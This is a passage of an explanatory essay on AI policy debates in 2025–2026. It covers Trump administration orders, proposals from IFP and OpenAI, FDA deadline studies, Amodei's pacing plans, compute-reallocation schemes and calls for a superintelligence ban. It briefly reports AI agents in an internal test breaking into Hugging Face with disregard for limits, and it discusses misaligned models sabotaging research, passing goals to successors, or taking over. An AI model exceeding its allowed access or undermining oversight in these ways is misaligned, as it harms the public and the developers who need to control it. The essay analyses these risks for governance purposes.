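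Others favour speed because they think catastrophe is likelier if someone else builds advanced AI first. Stronger evidence of danger might make them want to go faster, since it would then be worse to let China build the dangerous system. They might change their minds if they had evidence that China would keep to a verifiable agreement, or if they became convinced that no country could control a superintelligence, because then it would matter much less who built it.

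A similar worry is about the power needed to stop AI. At a DealBook panel in November, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). More evidence that AI is dangerous would not be enough to persuade someone who agrees with Hodak, who would need to see a way to enforce a ban with limited inspections.

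Trump draws on both beliefs, which are hard to reconcile. If AI is powerful enough to decide which country "wins", it is probably powerful enough to do enormous damage, so the two beliefs are consistent only if American companies can reliably control what they build. Erdil, by contrast, thinks an imminent explosion is unlikely but does not conclude that the US should race. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

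### US policy since January 2025

The Trump administration has put much of this case into practice. Its executive order of 23 January 2025, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", called for a federal AI action plan to strengthen American dominance (Moore & Van Allen, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions*). The administration published the plan that July.

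In the absence of a comprehensive federal law, several states had passed their own. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Trump's order of 11 December 2025 pursued a similar aim without Congress. It told federal officials to:

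- set up a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that have them
- consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them
- consider a federal standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws

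The order also called for a draft federal law that would replace conflicting state rules but leave states free to protect children, regulate data centres and decide how their own agencies use AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Greenberg Traurig expected that states might challenge this one in court.

The order never mentions loss of control, and its main example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which has little to do with catastrophe. The order's disclosure provisions matter more for frontier AI, because a state law that requires developers to report safety tests or incidents could conflict with a weaker federal standard.

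The administration became somewhat more open to oversight in 2026, setting up voluntary reviews in June and signing an accord with companies in September, but it still resisted binding rules. Trump said on 13 September that "we can put guardrails", then dismissed the people asking for them. He said all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

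He said much the same on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on his next words. Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strong American laws as well as treaties, while the second is mainly a rejection of international control. Both reports say he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

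The administration does favour slowing AI in China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a US licence before supplying advanced American AI chips to customers there. The rule is meant to keep China from using the chips remotely. It shows that the administration is willing to restrict compute when it expects most of the burden to fall on a rival.

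## The case that safety need not cost speed

Jensen Huang thinks nobody has to choose between speed and safe products, a view that leaves governments with little to do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that the choice is mostly avoidable, but they want governments to start work at once. In the strategy they call radical optionality, a government avoids heavy regulation now while it builds the staff, information and legal authority it would need to regulate well later. The strategy is radical in that they would set almost no limit on the money and political effort governments put into preparation.

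The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and the fourth is that it takes years to build institutions that can provide that oversight.

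If so, a government that waits for proof of danger will be unprepared, but one that writes detailed rules today will probably regulate the wrong thing, as advocates of full speed also say. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

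### What governments could do now

Winter and Bullock propose the following measures, and they think each would cost little speed:

- Companies would report safety information to the government and publish their safety policies. Under a rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. State laws mostly require documents that companies were already publishing.
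- Outside auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. This takes more work than a report, but some leading companies have asked for it.
- Employees could warn the government of serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law. The company only has to refrain from punishing them, though it may face some frivolous lawsuits.
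- Agencies, allied governments and companies would share safety information. Part of this means relaxing antitrust law, which removes a burden.
- Regulators would be able to update their definitions, and some rules would take effect only if a stated danger appeared. Until then, such rules cost companies almost nothing.
- Governments would test frontier models and subsidise independent testers, mostly at taxpayers' expense.
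- Security agencies would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, using expertise that companies would otherwise have to develop themselves.
- Governments would hire AI experts faster, pay them more, and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.
- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach. This adds no new rule, but it leaves companies exposed to conflicting state ones.

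The case is strongest for reports and whistleblower protection, which barely affect engineers' work, and weaker for the unlimited budget. Winter and Bullock argue that a 5% chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify the cost of almost any measure, even if the money achieved nothing else. That may be true of money, but skilled people are scarce too, and a bigger budget cannot quickly create more of them. An expert who joins a government testing team may have to leave a company's safety team.

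### Two sets of proposals for Washington

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes faster innovation, published 23 recommendations in response to the AI employees' July letter. IFP meant them to be low-regret policies, worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. It wanted each one to address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and bring benefits or have little downside even if AI never automates AI research. It also wanted the policies to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

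OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two months earlier. It would turn the parts shared by three state laws into a federal law that overrides state rules on the same risks. Both plans give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

| Kind of measure | IFP | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
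| Information | Data on how much AI research AI systems do; incident reports; a chip registry; at least $84 million a year for CAISI | Published safety policies; yearly outside audits; incident reports; a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release |
| Security | Guidelines against the theft of weights; a highly secure government data centre; stronger cyber defences | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders; stronger cyber and biological defences |
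| Research funding | Prizes, test hardware and federal programmes for verifying how others use their chips | Grants for groups that develop tests and audits |
| Restrictions | Tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China; screening of DNA orders | Tighter export controls; a ban on unevaluated frontier models in federal agencies |

Most of the restrictions fall on China or on government purchasing, so neither plan would slow an American developer much. IFP would also have Congress speed up construction of power lines and data centres. The evaluation in OpenAI's plan is the measure most likely to delay a release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

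### The race to the top

Some people expect competition to drive much of the improvement in safety without government action. Anthropic's founders popularised the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a company can gain by being safer and so push its rivals to copy it. Customers may prefer an agent that will not leak their data, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that shares their concern.

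The main evidence is that companies copy one another. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies by May 2024. That month Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligence, resigned, complaining that safety had lost out to products. He soon joined Anthropic. Competition has also reached across borders. IFP points out that both American and Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

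These examples show that voluntary policies can spread and that a reputation for safety can attract staff. They are weaker evidence that companies will take expensive precautions, since a company can publish a policy without giving up much compute. Customers also pay mainly for their own protection. A hospital has good reason to want a model that handles its records correctly, but little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger, who may also be a paying customer, from using the same model to design a virus. Amodei, the best-known advocate of the race to the top, was asking for pacing by September 2026, so he evidently no longer thought competition was enough.

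### Why companies and governments leave free measures unused

If a safety measure is useful and has no downside, companies and governments should already have adopted it. Some governments have adopted such measures. California and New York require frontier companies to publish safety policies, and the European Union has stricter reporting rules. The measures not yet adopted may have no net downside for society as a whole but still burden whoever would have to take them.

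Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $1 billion in expected damage to the public. If the company expects courts to make it pay for only 0.5% of that damage, the safeguard saves it only $5 million in liability, so a purely profit-seeking company will do without it. Winter and Bullock want legislators to reform liability law because they doubt that existing law makes companies take as much care as the public would want.

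Other gaps exist because officials don't know which dangers to ask about. IFP says that much of the crucial information about automated AI research stays inside the companies, and few people outside them have the skills to interpret it. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, which would let rivals check each other's use of chips.

Companies may also avoid a safety measure because they would have to take it alone. IFP's example is data from experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A developer that left this data out of training might end up with a model worse at biology than its rivals'. If every developer left the data out and could prove it, nobody would fall behind. But they would need a way to check one another without revealing trade secrets, and they may worry that an agreement would break antitrust law.

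Governments also have coordination problems. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The companies covered by the Commerce Department's reporting rule did not object to its basic idea, though some wanted changes. Some conservatives objected to its use of the Defense Production Act, a law on the supply of goods for national defence. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The rule would have taken developers almost no time to follow, but nobody in power wanted to make the political effort needed to keep it.

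These explanations answer the objection reasonably well. But they also mean that many safety measures that don't slow progress need a government to require them or to bring rivals together. Sceptics such as David Sacks dislike this kind of government involvement.

### Whether the free measures are enough

Winter and Bullock's programme would help a government see that it needed to stop a training run, but would not give it the power to do so. They deliberately left broader emergency powers off their list because officials could abuse them. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They add that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to do the same things quickly. They also accept that preparation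 may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing.

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the information measures. IFP says neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose it. The plan OpenAI had published a month earlier called for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents were running in an internal test. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would cover internal use and give companies 72 hours to report. But OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert, so the bill would hardly have sped up disclosure. OpenAI's plan also includes periodic outside reviews of how companies monitor their internal systems. A good reviewer might have understood the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May, and the review would have delayed the company much less than the break-in did.

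In case such warnings become serious, IFP proposes that CAISI set danger thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a system crossed one, the government would encourage developers to move compute and staff from that research to safety work, or to serving customers and building new applications. IFP argues that innovation as a whole need not slow down, because more people would get to use the AI that already exists. That could well be true of adoption, but frontier capability would advance more slowly than it otherwise could. Safety and speed therefore still conflict once the danger is serious, and they conflict from the start for any safety technique with an alignment tax.

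### Speed and safety in drug approval

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers can use their records to count some of the gains and losses. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return aims to decide on applications by a deadline, which is now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others.

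Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefits of faster access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act with the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe. They estimated the economic gains from data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals, then converted them into years of life. They found that faster review saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most about 56,000. To get that upper limit, they blamed the act for every safety withdrawal since it began and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. On these figures faster review was clearly worth it, since even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm.

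The estimate of harm is less cautious than it looks because it relies on reports of side effects that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. The harm from a single drug could outweigh years of gains from faster review. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Estimates based on the records of a large Californian health plan range from about 39,000 to 62,000 US deaths. At roughly 16 years lost per death, the lower number comes to more than 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of the benefit. An FDA official dismissed the death estimates as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway.

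Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that its records of approval times differed from theirs. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug evaluation, said that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five of the FDA's most serious label warnings, but said the agency had missed many as well. The corrected analysis raised the rate for other drugs to 5% but still found more problems among those approved near a deadline (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

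Later work mostly supports the link between approval deadlines and drug safety problems, although some researchers have questioned how robust it is. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about labels and risks, but note that the deadlines could still do more good than harm.

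Perhaps difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly tests this explanation by looking at dates that have no legal force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before the end of a year, the end of a month or a major holiday had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after the researchers allowed for the type of disease and other differences. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest. Cohen and colleagues estimate that this pattern leads to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients gained from earlier approval. If regulators are usually too cautious, some of the rushing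 may have helped.

The 1992 act combined extra staff with a time limit, so Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. More reviewers can finish sooner without doing worse work, while a deadline can force them to decide before they are ready. The benefit of more reviewers supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on hiring, but the risk of rushed decisions also applies to the time limit in OpenAI's plan. OpenAI says that mandatory evaluations should begin only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to carry them out. But a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, whereas an AI model could go on sale with its evaluation unfinished. Its developer would then have little reason to help CAISI finish on time. And if someone stole or published the model's weights, no regulator could withdraw it as Merck withdrew Vioxx.

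## The case for slowing the most advanced systems

Good preparation and cheap safeguards may not be enough if AI becomes more capable faster than developers learn to control it. Supporters of pacing would slow development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can keep up. They still want advanced AI, so they have to explain which activities they would slow, by how much, and how anyone would check compliance.

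Dario Amodei recently came to support a slowdown. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei already thought in January 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, but he considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies held back. On 12 September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still puts great weight on AI's benefits. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

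### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. METR, an outside evaluator, gave this some support in November when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei fears that if the trend continues, models will improve too quickly for people to understand and control them.

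His other reason was the Hugging Face attack in July. It hurt nobody and cost little, but he argues that more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

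This forecast assumes that agents become much more capable while staying as badly aligned as they were in July, and that defenders improve more slowly. Neither assumption is certain. But AI-driven research makes incidents like July's more worrying, because after a harmless failure, developers have less time to fix the cause before a stronger model can repeat it.

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that AI may advance faster than defenders and lawmakers can respond, which is a reason to slow down even if AI never escapes human control. Defenders may still be dealing with one model's hacking skills when an equivalent model becomes free to download, and Congress may take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to produce a new generation of models. He also thinks pacing could appeal to people who want AI to flourish, because a moderate slowdown now could make it less likely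 that politicians frightened by AI progress will shut down a laboratory or take control of the industry.

### Three steps towards a slower pace

Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals. It has since let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

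Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

Both kinds of agreement depend on the evaluators. A company that has promised to slow down cannot easily prove that it has, because most of the relevant work happens on its own computers long before any release. Its rivals will suspect it of cheating and have a reason to cheat themselves. An evaluator who can read the training records could reassure them.

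### Five principles for a US law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to put the plan into effect. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains, and would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
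- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
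- The government would pace the frontier directly, either by limiting the compute that companies spend on AI research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold until their safeguards catch up.

Amodei wants to prevent the strong form of recursive self-improvement, but he sees no harm in using models for small jobs such as writing code to filter training data. According to the passage Lifland quotes from the essay, the law needs a principled line between the two. Amodei's answer is the waiting period, which draws the line by the model's age, so regulators don't have to decide how much automation is too much.

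For the fifth part, Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both methods but prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Blocking would give a company that wants to train its next model sooner a reason to make it safer, whereas under a compute limit the company would have to wait however safe the model was.

The law would go much further than the White House Accord, because the government could stop a training run. It would also leave more power with the states than OpenAI's plan, which would override state rules on the same risks. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a careless company from lawsuits.

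### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh notes that the company's safety and security staff may use the model immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may lengthen.

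Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is separate from Anthropic's pause on general releases, which lasts until the company improves the software that detects misuse. Johnson, however, describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model.

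Dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, are now following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

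Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland disagrees. His group's computer model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Amodei is counting the time lost on one training run, but Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during those weeks and use them when the run begins.

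The same model gives the waiting period more credit:

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

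Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, The Straits Times reports, despite what Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes as mounting criticism from the AI safety community. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer slowdown, but it counts slightly against the fear that any pause would drive them away.

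### Four ways to enforce a slower pace

A law that limits the pace of AI needs something inspectors can measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four options, starting with the simplest. It favors choosing only one of the second and third, and gives its numbers as examples.

The first is a temporary pause in which a company must use all its working compute to serve outside customers. It can keep earning money, but it has no compute left to train a better model. The group thinks the US government could impose this almost immediately. Inspectors would have to see what the company's computers were running and confirm that the customers were real outsiders. A company could get around the rule by selling computing time to a friendly firm that would produce training data and sell it back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated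 data from outsiders or training on their customers' data. It would be harder to stop a company from stockpiling training data before the pause.

The second option allows some research to continue. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25% to safety nonprofits. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. If that company had 100,000 identical chips, the number used for capability research would fall from 64,000 to at most 5,000.

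Inspectors would check the customers' share as they would in a pause. The safety share is harder to check because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its own work than any inspector. The group proposes making the company publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for the compute and give the benefit to its rivals. It could still technically comply by publishing unimportant results and asking inspectors to keep the valuable ones secret. It might also keep its best code out of safety experiments, which would make them less useful. The group suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules seem to work.

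In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler version for the same group. A company would log each computing job, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. The government could then limit the share spent on capability research. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI-driven research by a year, but they think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Their scheme would fail if a company hid some of its chips or reported busy ones as idle. Leicht likewise thinks limits on compute would be fairly easy to game.

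Under the third option, a company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is three to four and a half times as long as the one Amodei proposes. The public would probably get to use a new model before it could speed up research, and a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage that research or pass its goals on to its successor. The rule would also do little harm if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt the danger of a speedup have less reason to object.

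Inspectors would have to look at what each recent model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which is not always obvious. An engineer who asks a new model to repair a data-processing program may be helping customers or preparing the next training run. If the law exempted safety research and testing, a company could relabel its capability work as safety work. The rule would also have to cover updates, because a company might keep improving an old model while claiming that its training ended long ago.

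The fourth option limits danger directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would combine their estimates, and no company could exceed, for example, 1% a month. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

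1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

This is close to the group's own illustration, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover and this kind of regulation lowers the risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group admits that the limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

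The calculation also shows a weakness in a monthly limit. The group guesses that the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed. If slower development stretched it to 30 months, three companies each staying exactly at the limit would run a total risk of about 60%. Regulators would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or cap the total risk.

Assessors cannot observe a 1% risk, so they would have to judge whether a company could contain a model that turned out more capable than expected, and whether managers would withdraw one that misbehaved. A company could appear to comply by writing impressive plans it did not intend to follow, or by pressing the assessors for a lower estimate.

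### Whether to limit compute or judge safety

In August, the AI Futures Project considered the risk limit the best system in principle, but warned that a government could use the subjective judgments involved to punish a company it disliked. By the end of November, one of its writers was advising against any such system for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to guess while companies pressed them for approval, and a reckless company might receive official approval.

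Westover adds that AI development should slow down before it reaches a dangerous point, even if that point is known exactly, because slowing down may take longer than expected. Stopping only the models that assessors judge unsafe also does nothing to prevent theft, since a spy could steal a new training method from a company long before it built a dangerous model. Westover would prefer a six-month lag on models used for research, tight limits on research compute, or both.

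This is a serious objection to Amodei's preferred method, which also requires someone to judge whether safeguards are good enough. His point about incentives still holds, because a compute limit slows careful and careless companies equally. But Westover has the better argument for now, because an inspector who miscounts a company's chips by a few per cent will still slow it down, while one who misjudges a model's safety may let through a model the rule was meant to stop. Leicht would eventually combine safety standards with limits on resources and on the rate of progress, and regulators could rely more on safety judgments as those judgments become more accurate.

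Supporters also disagree about when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow the frontier aggressively once AI has automated so much programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought an aggressive slowdown was already clearly worthwhile, while others expected little or no benefit from starting so early. They all wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately so that governments and companies could gain experience.

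### Objections and replies

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators may not stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's backers pay evaluators that much, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Bank supervisors can restrain banks because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without such government backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy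 company collapsed in scandal.

Amodei's November outline answers part of this objection. The law would require companies to give evaluators access, let the government block dangerous models, and leave companies open to lawsuits. But evaluators could still hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate. One remedy would be to pay evaluators from a fee on all frontier companies, as drug companies' fees pay for FDA reviewers, and to bar evaluators from joining those companies for several years.

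Amodei argues that a leading company such as Anthropic can do more to draw others towards good practice, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to copy woefully inadequate.

China's government has also objected, calling the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The charge has some basis. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as an attempt to preserve an American advantage.

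However, the foreign ministry's spokesman complained of confrontation and "malicious competition", and did not rule out common limits. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US slow first and see whether China follows. It estimates that the US leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the US stopped advancing, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. By these estimates, the US would have time to speed up again if China kept racing. A US slowdown would probably do more to persuade China than another warning about Chinese power.

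Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between rivals would need government support. But a law that imposes the same waiting period on every company requires no agreement between them. The problem is therefore most serious before Congress acts, when companies that fear being overtaken would like to slow down together.

The last objection comes from people who want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take the company past the point where it could stop its AI. The rule's six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should accept any delay it can, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic,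 by contrast, has adopted less than a quarter of the minimum that its chief executive recommends for everyone.

A company that waited 90 days after each model while its rivals waited none could soon lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over them. This risk explains the gap between 14 days and 60, and it means voluntary delays will stay short unless rivals copy them or Congress acts. Lifland considers even the 14-day rule's effect "non-negligible" if Anthropic follows it throughout the period of rapid progress, and he also values the rule as practice. Anthropic will have to decide, case by case, which uses of a new model count as AI research, and any legal waiting period would depend on the same decisions.

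## The case for stopping until safety is shown

A halt would stop frontier development until developers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take two years or forty. A 60-day waiting period, by contrast, ends on schedule even if no one has learned to control the new model. Supporters of a halt worry that such pacing only delays the danger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposed law would still allow dangerous progress.

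### From the 2023 letter to a conditional ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July. Governments held a safety summit and began asking for reports on large training runs, but none imposed a moratorium.

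The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories would lift the ban only if most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supported building it. They did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

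Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the idea to Congress in September 2026, and a British bill has the same aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

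*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the ban to any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could therefore be illegal even if it obeyed every order to shut down. This ban is stricter than the one in the 2025 statement because no evidence of safety would end it. The bill's pause is much easier to end, since ending it requires a working regulator but no scientific consensus.

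### Why the first failure could be the last

The fullest argument for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on technical alignment for about two decades before turning mainly to policy. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will not stay at human level for long, because computers are faster than brains, engineers can add more of them, and AI systems could improve their own designs. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed every human player within three days.

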